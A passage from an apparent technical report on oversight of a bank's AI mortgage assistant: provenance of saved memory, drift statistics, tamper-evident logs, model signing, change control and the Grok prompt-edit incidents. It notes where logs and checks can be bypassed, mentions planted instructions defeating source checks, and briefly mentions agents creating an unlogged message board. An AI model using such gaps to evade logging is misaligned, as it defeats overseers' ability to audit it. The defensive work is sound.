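A saved input can become misleading without an attack on the assistant. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), by Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, examined software that merges and rewrites saved notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, claims lost the restrictions that came with their source. At the bank, "the customer thinks she qualifies for 3.9%" could become "the customer qualifies for 3.9%". According to Shah and Kathrotia's account of the study, labelling each saved note with the authority behind it eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted from these losses.

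The bank therefore needs to watch four kinds of input.

| Input | What the record should contain | How it could have a lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's prompt | Time, session, hash of the text | The assistant saves a preference or a claim |
| Retrieved document | Source, version, hash, level of trust | The assistant copies a sentence into a note |
| Tool result | The call that produced it, hash, level of trust | The assistant stores an outdated rate as a fact |
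| Memory write | Writer, old and new versions, sources, any approval | The harness loads the note in later sessions |

The harness has to set the level of trust, because a web page can contain a line claiming to come from the bank. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that one planted line defeated a simple check of sources in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this. They also found that existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

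Shah and Kathrotia tested whether records of inputs and memory add anything to a log of tool calls. They ran 240 controlled sequences of agent steps and introduced a fault into half of them. The faults included injected instructions, restrictions lost from memory and the reuse of an old approval. The log of tool calls alone exposed 20 of the 120 faults, while the full set of records exposed 118. Neither produced a false alarm in the 120 normal runs.

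When the researchers removed the fields that link each piece of text to its sources, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. But they built the recorder and chose the faults themselves, and they say live systems still need broader testing. The experiment is good evidence that tool-call logs miss changes inside the harness, but much weaker evidence that a bank would catch 98% of them.

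### Counting what customers ask

Records of single inputs don't show whether the overall mix is changing. Operators measure this by sorting inputs into categories and comparing their shares in two periods. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a category's share in the reference period, qᵢ is its current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. If no share has changed, the index is zero. Suppose the bank sorts conversations into three topics:

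| Topic | March share | June share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 70% | 50% | −0.20 × ln(0.50/0.70) = 0.067 |
| Changing repayments | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Missed payments | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.177, or about 0.18 |

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) quotes the usual rule of thumb that an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means significant change that requires action. The boundaries are conventions. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls anything above 0.2 significant, while *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the middle band as a small change. The bank's 0.18 falls in the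 middle band on all three scales, so it would call for a closer look but not be an emergency.

The shift matters because the bank tested its assistant on March's mix of questions. Suppose the assistant gives acceptable answers to 99% of questions about rates, 95% about repayments and 85% about missed payments. Its overall share of acceptable answers would fall from 96.8% to 95.0% between March and June, even though the assistant had not changed. Without a record of inputs, the bank might search for an unlogged modification that never happened.

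The fixed bands ignore the number of conversations behind the shares. Ba recommends a statistical test that takes it into account:

T = (n × m) / (n + m) × PSI

Here n and m are the numbers of conversations in the two periods. With three categories, T would exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time if the underlying mix had not changed. With 50 conversations in each period, the bank's figures give T = 25 × 0.177 = 4.4, so the apparent shift could easily be chance. With 100 in each period, T is 8.9, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 in each period, any index above about 0.0012 would put T above 5.99, including shifts far too small to matter. The bank therefore still has to judge whether a probable change is important. The calculation also assumes conversations are independent, which is doubtful when one news story prompts thousands of similar questions.

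Small categories can also distort the index. In the bank's table, missed payments contribute slightly more to the index than interest rates do, although their share moved only half as far. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), one such category can dominate the total and set off false alarms. The formula is undefined if a category is empty in either period. For data with small categories, Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it can handle zeros. Its upper limit keeps it stable, but it is also less sensitive to change.

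These statistics are poor at finding a single dangerous input, whichever formula is used. If one conversation in 10,000 moved from interest rates to missed payments, the index would be about 0.0000001, and if the topic stayed the same, it would be exactly zero. The lender's letter with a hidden instruction would count as one more question about rates. The index also misses any change in wording within a topic. It is useful for deciding when an old test no longer represents what customers ask, but tracing a particular change requires the individual records.

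### Storage, privacy and deletion

Text logs take up little space. The entries in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment averaged 524 bytes. At 20 entries per conversation and 10,000 conversations a day, the mortgage assistant would produce about 105 megabytes a day, or 38 gigabytes a year. Agents that work by looking at a screen need much more space, since the screenshots from a thousand transfers can take up from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. Reading the records takes more work than storing them, as METR found with the OpenAI transcripts.

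Privacy is a harder constraint. A full log of mortgage conversations would hold incomes, debts and reasons for missed payments, and people with no other business with the customer could read them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata rather than raw text. The main log would hold hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls.

An ordinary hash doesn't always hide what it represents. If the bank hashed a customer's income to the nearest £1,000, somebody could instantly hash all 200 possible values up to £200,000 and see which one matched. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret number, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest using one for identifiers in the log. Even a keyed hash can only be used to check a copy of the text that somebody has kept. An auditor deciding whether a note broke the bank's rules needs to read it, so the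 bank must store the text, either encrypted or behind access controls.

*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete the text later without breaking the log. The system encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry, and the hashes that link the entries cover the decision and a fingerprint of the contents. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and logs the deletion. An auditor can still verify that the entry existed and what the decision was, but nobody can recover the customer's words.

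This works better for a finished conversation than for one that left a note in the assistant's memory. Shah and Kathrotia argue that an operator has to keep any part of a session that fed into memory for as long as the memory itself. Otherwise a reviewer could see which message a note came from but not what the message said. If the bank deleted conversations at the legal minimum of six months but kept notes for five years, most of its notes would have no readable source. It could delete each note along with its source, but the assistant would then lose the customer's preferences. Or it could keep the few messages behind each note, which means holding some personal data for much longer.

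Model providers set their own retention periods, which aren't based on the bank's needs. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, and kept data sent through its API for up to 30 days. That May, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against the company ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises to users. From that September, it no longer had to keep new data under the order.

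OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention, under which the company keeps no prompts or outputs after answering a request. A bank has good reasons to want such a contract, but if the provider discovered in September that a model had misbehaved in June, it would have no transcripts of the bank's conversations to review. The bank's log would be the only detailed record, and if the bank had kept only hashes, nobody could find out what the model had written.

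## How tamper-evident logs work

The store behind the bank's log blocks changes to old entries, but anyone with administrator permissions can usually bypass the store and edit its files directly. A tamper-evident log combines hashes, secret keys and copies held by outsiders so that such an edit creates an inconsistency an auditor can find.

### A chain of three records

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a fingerprint of 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the previous hash:

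hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the i-th record, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. An auditor checks the log by recomputing every hash from h₀ onward and comparing each with the stored one. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03, memory write: "prefers fixed rates" | 3c7e |
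| 2 | 14:10, memory write: "recommend the five-year fixed rate first" | 91b0 |
| 3 | 14:22, prompt template 32 installed | e45a |

Suppose an intruder changes the note in record 2 to "prefers email". The check on entry 1 still succeeds. For entry 2, the auditor computes the hash of 3c7e and the altered record, gets 5d28 instead of 91b0, and the check fails. If the intruder also replaces the stored hash with 5d28, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because the hash of 5d28 and record 3 is 07f3 instead of e45a.

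The intruder can also replace e45a, and then every check succeeds. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can recompute the rest of the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents that needed about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, the bank could rewrite a year of the mortgage assistant's log, or 73 million entries, in about an hour. An auditor would notice only if they had kept an earlier copy of the last hash.

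A chain is also easy to shorten. If the intruder deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events, the chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It did not expose them at the last event, because no later hash depended on that event. This weakness is serious because the newest entries are the most likely to describe a break-in.

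### Keys that the recorder erases

An intruder can't recompute a chain if the calculation needs a secret key they don't have. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a fingerprint that can't be computed without such a key. But a recorder that always used the same key would have to store it, and an intruder who took over the machine could use that key to rewrite the whole log.

Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, a paper that dates back to a 1998 version, studied keys that change over time. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain, and published a journal version of the design in 1999. It works as follows:

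1. The recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A₁. Only the trusted machine keeps a permanent copy.
2. The recorder adds entry i to the hash chain and computes a tag for it, Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ).
3. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ).
4. It erases Aᵢ.

The trusted machine can compute every later key from A₁ and check all the tags. An intruder who takes over the recorder after entry 3 finds only A₄. To alter record 2 without detection, they would need A₂ to make a new tag, and computing A₂ from A₄ would require reversing the hash function. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from Aᵢ, so the intruder can't read the old entries.

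| What the intruder does | Whether the trusted machine can detect it |
|---|---|
| Alters an entry from before the break-in | Yes, by checking that entry's tag |
| Deletes an entry from the middle of the log | Yes, because the later hashes and tags no longer fit |
| Cuts off the end of the log | Only if it knows how long the log should be |
| Writes false entries after the break-in | No |
| Acts without creating an entry | No |

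Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, pointed out that cutting entries off the end of a log can go unnoticed. A log cut back to entry 900 looks the same as one that has recorded nothing since entry 900. The intruder can't add a believable entry 901, because the recorder has erased that key, so the log has to appear inactive after the cut. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the recorder writes a closing entry and erases its last key when it finishes a log, which partly solves the problem. The bank could close a log every hour and start another, which would leave at most an hour's entries open to this kind of cut.

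Ma and Tsudik also found that an intruder who has the current key can alter an old record, recompute the chain and put a valid tag on the new last hash. Schneier and Kelsey treat a correct tag on the last hash as confirmation of everything before it, so an auditor who checked only that tag would miss the change. The tags on the older entries would no longer match, so the auditor has to check all of them.

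Ma and Tsudik's design combines all the tags or signatures into one value and erases the separate ones. An intruder can't remove the last few entries' contributions from the combined value, so a shortened log fails the check. However, an auditor who wants to check one entry has to verify the whole log. Keeping the separate signatures as well would make it easy to check entries individually, but it would let an intruder build a valid combined value for a shorter log unless the design adds further protection.

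All of these designs assume that the recorder is honest until somebody breaks into it. A bank that wanted to deceive its regulator could keep a copy of A₁ and rewrite the log whenever it liked. Solving this problem requires somebody outside the bank. Anyone trusted with A₁ to check the tags could also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates writing a log from verifying it, so that an auditor can check entries without being able to forge them.

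### Proofs from a tree of hashes

An outsider can't easily check a long chain, because confirming one old entry means working through every entry after it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that proving one randomly chosen event was in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data, while their own design needed about 3 kilobytes.

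Their design is based on a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. Here is a tree for eight records:

```
                          root
                 /                    \
            h1234                      h5678
           /      \                   /      \
        h12        h34            h56         h78
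       /   \      /   \          /   \       /   \
      h1   h2    h3   h4        h5   h6     h7   h8
      |    |     |    |         |    |      |    |
      r1   r2    r3   r4        r5   r6     r7   r8
```

In this tree, h5 is the hash of record 5, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together, and so on up to the root. Changing any record changes every hash on the path from it to the root. The log's owner signs the root and gives it to the auditor.

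A **proof of inclusion** shows that a record is in the log. If the auditor has record 6 and the signed root, the owner supplies only three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then does four calculations:

1. Hash record 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, record 6 was in the log when the owner signed the root. To make up hashes that lead from a different record to the same root, the owner would have to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

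A proof for a log of eight records needs three hashes because 8 = 2³, and doubling the log adds only one more. A log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Twenty 32-byte hashes take up 640 bytes, which is less than many of the records.

A **proof of consistency** shows that the owner has only added records since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the root in the morning, when the log had six records, and gets a new root in the evening, when it has eight. The owner supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor makes two comparisons:

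- The hash of h1234 and h56 should equal the morning root.
- The hash of h1234 and h5678, where h5678 is the hash of h56 and h78, should equal the evening root.

If both match, the first six records haven't changed. If somebody had altered record 3 during the day, h1234 would be different, and no single value of h1234 would make both comparisons match. The auditor can check this without seeing any of the records, and for a million records the proof takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

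Certificate Transparency uses such trees for the certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. In 2011 intruders compromised the certificate company DigiNotar, which then issued false certificates, and engineers at Google began work on public logs that would make such certificates easier to notice. Chrome has required companies to log all new certificates since April 2018. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the calculations for both kinds of proof. The industry has not adopted version 2.0 as a whole, but the calculations are useful for any tamper-evident log. The log adds one byte to the front of a record before hashing it, and a different byte to the front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise somebody might be able to present a pair of hashes as a record.

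### Measurements from 2009

Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on four million log messages from 13 university servers, repeated 20 times to make 80 million. The system could add 1,750 events a second on an ordinary desktop processor of the time. Signing the roots took 83% of the processor time, and moving that work to other processors raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The mortgage assistant's 200,000 entries a day average about 2.3 a second, far below even the slower rate.

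How quickly the system produced proofs depended mainly on where the data was stored. It produced 8,600 proofs of inclusion a second for the newest five million events, which were in working memory, but only 32 a second for events chosen from anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch data from a hard disk. The tree also nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14 gigabytes of messages.

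Crosby and Wallach also showed how to delete old records without making the rest of the log suspect. They label each record with a few attributes, and each higher hash in the tree covers a summary of the attributes below it. The bank could use this to delete ordinary conversations after six months and prove that it hadn't deleted any entries labelled as memory writes. In one test, the system deleted 98% of the log, keeping only the events from a single server, and built the reduced tree in 14 seconds.

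The proof depends on accurate labels. If the harness labelled a memory write as an ordinary conversation, the bank could delete it and still produce a valid proof. Auditors would have to check samples of the labels before the bank deleted the records. They would also have to finish any checks that use old roots before then, because deleting a whole branch of the tree makes some later proofs impossible.

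### Witnesses and split histories

A dishonest owner can defeat the protection of a Merkle tree by keeping two versions of the log, each with its own tree. Suppose the bank shows its regulator a log in which record 6 is a harmless preference, while its internal auditors see one in which record 6 tells the assistant to recommend a particular mortgage. Each log has a signed root that passes every test unless the regulator and the auditors compare roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could miss this kind of deception. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave remedies to other work.

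Crosby and Wallach address this by having readers share the roots they receive. Whoever adds a record immediately passes the new signed root to several auditors, who exchange roots and demand proof that the roots are consistent with each other. Each root must be checked by at least one auditor, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. If two auditors find different signed roots for a log of the same length, the bank's own signatures are strong evidence against it.

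A witness makes this comparison routine. It is an independent party that keeps the latest root and follows a short procedure:

1. The bank sends the witness its new root, with a proof of consistency from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and refuses to sign if it fails.
3. If the proof succeeds, the witness signs the new root and keeps it for the next comparison.
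4. The regulator and the auditors accept only roots that carry the witness's signature.

The bank can no longer maintain two histories, because once the witness has signed the root of the version with the harmless preference, the bank can't supply a valid proof that leads from that root to the other version. The witness sees only hashes, so the bank doesn't have to show it customer data. The witness also needs almost no storage, so using several takes few resources.

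Using several witnesses protects against one that is dishonest or out of service. If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, two conflicting roots can both be accepted only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three would have to sign both, so the system would withstand two dishonest witnesses. It could also keep working with one offline.

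A witness protects only the part of the log covered by the last root it signed. If the bank sent a root every hour, it could still rewrite up to an hour of history, or about 8,300 of the mortgage assistant's entries. Like the recorder, the witness must be beyond the reach of the system it helps to check.

Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early form of mutual witnessing. Two machines exchange the latest hashes of their chains, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. Anyone rewriting one log later would also have to rewrite the other. A bank and its model provider could do this without showing each other any records, though the exchange would give little protection if the two colluded.

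### Timestamps, write-once storage and blockchains

Witnesses are one of several ways to fix a log's history somewhere its owner can't change it.

| Method | What a reader has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Enough of the witnesses are honest | Somebody has to run them, and readers have to insist on their signatures |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | An owner could get timestamps for two different histories |
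| Write-once storage | The hardware and the people who control it | Somebody could destroy or replace the whole device |
| Public blockchain | The chain stays available and its old entries stay final | Fees, added complexity, and the need to know which account belongs to the log's owner |

A timestamping authority signs a root together with the time it received the root. This shows that the log existed in that form by that time, so the bank can't write a June entry in September and claim it is old. Some services also link each timestamp to the previous one and publish the latest hash, for example in a newspaper, so that the authority itself can't backdate. But an ordinary authority doesn't ask for a proof of consistency, so the bank could get timestamps for two histories in June and decide in September which one to show.

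Write-once storage prevents changes to old entries instead of revealing them. Schneier and Kelsey observe that cryptography cannot stop somebody from deleting a log, and that only something like a writable disc or a paper printout can. Some products enforce the write-once rule only in software on ordinary disks, where an insider with full access may be able to get round it.

A public blockchain is a record that many computers maintain, so its users don't have to agree on one company to run it. The bank would publish its root there at regular intervals. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared this with other methods and concluded that write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They say a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on an auditor in advance. They recommend a blockchain when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone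 to trust.

This comparison is mostly an argument, since they built and tested only the blockchain version. But it seems right for a bank. The bank knows who its regulator is, and the two could agree on witnesses. A blockchain would make more sense if the mortgage assistant dealt with agents from hundreds of other companies, any of which might later dispute what it had done.

### Agent Flight Recorder

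Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. It intercepts each tool call an agent makes and logs an event with the proposed action, any approval and the result. It links the events in a hash chain, puts each batch of 100 into a Merkle tree, and publishes one hash per batch on a blockchain. Each published hash also covers the previous batch, so removing a whole batch would leave a visible gap.

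Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time to measure what each contributed. They ran a simulated agent workload of 10,000 events on one computer.

| Design | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Split histories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events and hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
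| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain publication | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The full design took about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging, which is negligible. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the system prepared and signed a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. A production system could do that in the background. The small differences between the last three times are noise.

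The results on split histories support using witnesses. Hash chains and Merkle trees detected none of the split histories, because each version was valid on its own. Detecting them required comparing the second version with what had already been published from the first.

The cost depends almost entirely on the choice of blockchain. The researchers estimated fees from the computation each publication needed on a test network. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a secondary network that handles transactions in bulk. For the mortgage assistant's 200,000 entries a day, that comes to about $5 million a year on the main network or $1,700 on the secondary one. These estimates assume fixed fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, and both vary a lot.

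The perfect detection scores are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers chose the tampering themselves, ran each detection test once, and assumed that the auditor had the evidence needed for the check. They note that detecting whether the end of a log was cut off after a break-in requires a copy on another machine. Their only data from real agents came from five coding runs with 38 events in total, which they used to check speed, not detection.

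The design also protects privacy. The blockchain holds only hashes, and the recorder encrypts the full record of each event with a separate key. If an auditor needs to see three events out of a thousand, the bank can hand over three keys.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods can show that every event was logged. Suppose that on one Monday the mortgage assistant makes nine changes to its memory and the harness logs eight. On another Monday, the assistant makes only those eight changes. The two logs could be identical, with the same root, tags and witness signatures, so any calculation on them would give the same result, whatever hash function or tree was used. An auditor would need information from outside the log to tell the two days apart.

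Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their design, and that nobody could detect a missing event within a batch from the log alone. In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey similarly concluded that a clean log can't establish that a machine was secure before a given time, because a successful break-in may leave no entry. They add that an intruder could log a fake break-in hours after the real one.

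One partial remedy is for each program to number its changes before passing them to the recorder. If the memory service numbers its writes and the log contains 57 and 59 but not 58, an auditor knows that a write is missing. This wouldn't work if the recorder assigned the numbers, since an event that never arrived would leave no gap. Even when the program assigns them, numbering can't reveal a write that bypassed the memory service and so never got a number, or the loss of the most recent writes until another one arrives.

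Another remedy is a heartbeat, an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. It could include the number of entries so far. If a witness received a heartbeat at 14:07 with a count of 131,204, the bank couldn't later present a log that ended at entry 131,000. Missing heartbeats also reveal when the recorder stopped working. Ma and Tsudik recognised that entries at a fixed rate would help to expose a shortened log, but objected that most systems produce events irregularly and would waste resources this way. A separate heartbeat every minute avoids most of that waste because it adds only 1,440 entries a day, or 0.7% of the mortgage assistant's total. Heartbeats show that the recorder was running, but not that every event reached it.

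A third remedy is to compare the log with another party's records, as METR did with the message board in the Hugging Face case. The bank's model provider counts requests to charge for them. If its bill shows 50 more requests than the bank's log, at least 50 are missing from the log. Matching individual requests is better than comparing totals, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total.

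Two independent records can also help estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose the bank's log lists 200 calls to an outside property-valuation service, the service's own log lists 210, and 190 appear in both. The bank's log then contains 190/210, or about 90%, of the calls the service recorded. If it also contains about 90% of the calls the service missed, the true total is 200 × 210/190, or about 221. The two logs together list 220 different calls, so about one is probably missing from both. This estimate is reliable only if the gaps in one log are unrelated to the gaps in the other. If an agent deliberately avoided both logs, the estimate would be far too low.

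Outside records are also of limited use for self-modification, because no other company receives a note when the assistant saves it to the bank's own memory store. If the bank uses a model on a provider's servers, the provider receives the note later, whenever the harness loads it. If the provider returned a signed hash of each request, the bank would have independent evidence of the text its assistant had been given, and the provider would not have to keep that text.

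Certificate Transparency deals with omissions more effectively. A certificate company can issue a certificate without logging it, but a browser that requires proof of logging will reject it. The mortgage assistant's harness could apply the same rule and load only notes that come with a proof of inclusion in the log. A note saved by an unlogged route would then stay in the file without affecting any answers. The rule wouldn't help with actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email, or with a store that the harness doesn't control, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. An agent that could edit the harness could also remove the check.

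## Approving, signing and reversing changes

A harness that loads only logged notes will still load a harmful note if it was logged. Change control adds a decision about whether a change should take effect, and a way to undo it.

Suppose the bank introduces a new policy on early repayment, and its machine-learning team fine-tunes the mortgage assistant's model to explain it. This produces version 8 of the model, to replace version 7. The change goes through seven steps:

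1. **Proposal.** The engineer who trained version 8 files a request that gives the reason, the files affected, the training data and the way to restore version 7.
2. **Test.** A separate program runs both versions on the same 1,000 questions. The engineer can't edit the questions or the scoring.
3. **Approval.** A colleague who did not work on version 8 reads the results and accepts or rejects it.
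4. **Signature.** The release system signs the exact files that the colleague approved.
5. **Staged release.** The serving software sends 5% of conversations to version 8 and the rest to version 7.
6. **Log entry.** The recorder links the deployment to the request, the test results, the approval and the signature.
7. **Rollback.** If version 8 causes problems, operations staff reload version 7, and the recorder logs that as well.

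The test should compare the two versions question by question. If version 8 corrects 30 of version 7's wrong answers but gets 20 questions wrong that version 7 got right, its total score rises by one percentage point. A reviewer who saw only the total could approve version 8 without learning about the 20 new errors.

A staged release can expose problems that the test questions missed, but it needs time. If version 8 receives 5% of 10,000 daily conversations, it handles 500 a day. If it makes a serious error once in 1,000 conversations, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that no such error occurs on the first day. Over a week, the chance of seeing none falls to 3%. Two versions are in use during that week, so the log has to record which one answered each customer.

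Reloading version 7 restores the weights but leaves any notes the assistant saved while version 8 was running. Those notes could preserve part of the changed behaviour, as in Tallam's experiment. The bank can use the log to find them, then review or remove them.

### How a signature keeps an unapproved file from loading

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing AI models, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature separately, so the model's files don't change.

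To verify the model, a program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature. If somebody has altered one weight since version 8 was signed, the hash of the file containing that weight no longer matches. If they also replace the hash in the manifest, the signature is no longer valid, and they would need the private key to make a new one.

The signature has no effect unless some program checks it before loading the model. *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes one such program for Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many machines. When an operator starts an application labelled for checking, Kubernetes first runs a small verification program, and starts the application only if verification succeeds. Sigstore introduced this as alpha software and noted that its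 ordinary signing tools leave enforcement to the user.

The check runs only if the label is present when the application starts, so an engineer who could remove the label could avoid the check. It also runs only then, so it wouldn't detect a later change to the model in working memory. Some tools can also run without blocking anything. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes an audit mode for a related check on agents, which logs failed signatures but lets the agents run. Audit mode is useful while a company introduces signing, but an unapproved file would still load.

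A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key or account signed the file. If the engineer who trained version 8 could sign it with an accepted account, the signature wouldn't show that anyone else had approved it. Sigstore's program lets an operator specify whose signature to accept. The bank could accept only the release system's signature and set that system to sign only files with a recorded approval.

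Signing suits weights, prompt templates and harness code, which should stay the same between releases. If the bank signed the assistant's memory as a whole, every new note would make the check fail, so the bank would need to sign each note separately or rely on the log for notes.

Adoption of model signing seems limited. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has used the OpenSSF format to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signed models automatically when their authors uploaded them. But the summary of a conference talk, DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), says that companies almost never sign and verify AI models, although they do so for other software.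 That claim is the speaker's impression rather than a measurement.

### Compressed models

People may not run the model that was signed. Many users download a quantized version, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantization produces a new file with a new hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature doesn't show that the file came faithfully from the original weights. To check that, someone would have to repeat the compression and compare the results.

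Liu and Tsai checked whether outsiders had enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models in one popular format on Hugging Face, 198 had usable files. None recorded the full software environment that produced the file, including the compiler and the settings for decimal arithmetic, which can change the result. The format has no field for this information, which partly explains why none did.

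In four collections, Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of the files of one common type from the published information alone. After supplying two missing details, they recreated seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most servers. If the bank compresses version 8 after approval, it should therefore test and sign the compressed file and record how it was made.

### The unreviewed edits to Grok

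A review procedure gives little protection if someone with access to the system can bypass it. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an instruction from a rogue employee, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. He said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

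A second edit followed three months later. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said the edit had bypassed its review process for prompts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI investigated the edit and reversed it.

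xAI's statement promised controls on employees, which implies that a person made the May edit, but Neowin notes that xAI did not say who was responsible. Nothing indicates that Grok changed its own prompt in either case. The edits may also have been logged, since xAI could give the time of the second one. They got past the approval step, and a complete log would have helped xAI only after the prompt was in use.

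Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies that xAI announced:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

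The Decoder (2025) reported soon afterwards that the prompts were on GitHub, so xAI at least began to carry out the first promise. The public record from that month doesn't establish whether xAI published every change or carried out the other two remedies. Outsiders would have trouble checking those two, because they concern xAI's internal permissions and staff. Even when xAI publishes a prompt, readers can't tell whether its servers loaded the same text.

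A technical barrier would have been stronger than a rule for employees. If the serving software had rejected any prompt without a reviewer's signature, the person who made the edit would have needed the reviewer's key or the ability to turn off the check. Because the check can be turned off, a company has to protect it as carefully as the prompt.

### Changes an agent proposes to itself

The same procedure can apply when an agent writes the proposal. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a system that lets an agent suggest rules for its own future behaviour but leaves the decision to keep them to a separate program. The model's weights don't change. The system works in four stages:

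1. **Detect.** An automated evaluator scores the agent's work after each turn and looks for a lack of progress or a drop in quality.
2. **Notice.** The harness writes a description of the problem to a shared workspace.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice and writes a rule intended to prevent the problem.
4. **Validate.** A gate, which the agent can't edit, tests the rule and either keeps or discards it.

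Where possible, the gate replays earlier sessions with the new rule in force. It uses up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with some aspects that had gone well. The evaluator scores each session on several measures from 0 to 1. Let Δⱼ(i) be the change in measure j when the agent repeats session i with the rule, and let t be the measure that the rule is meant to improve. The gate keeps the rule only if

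Δₜ(i) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session i, and

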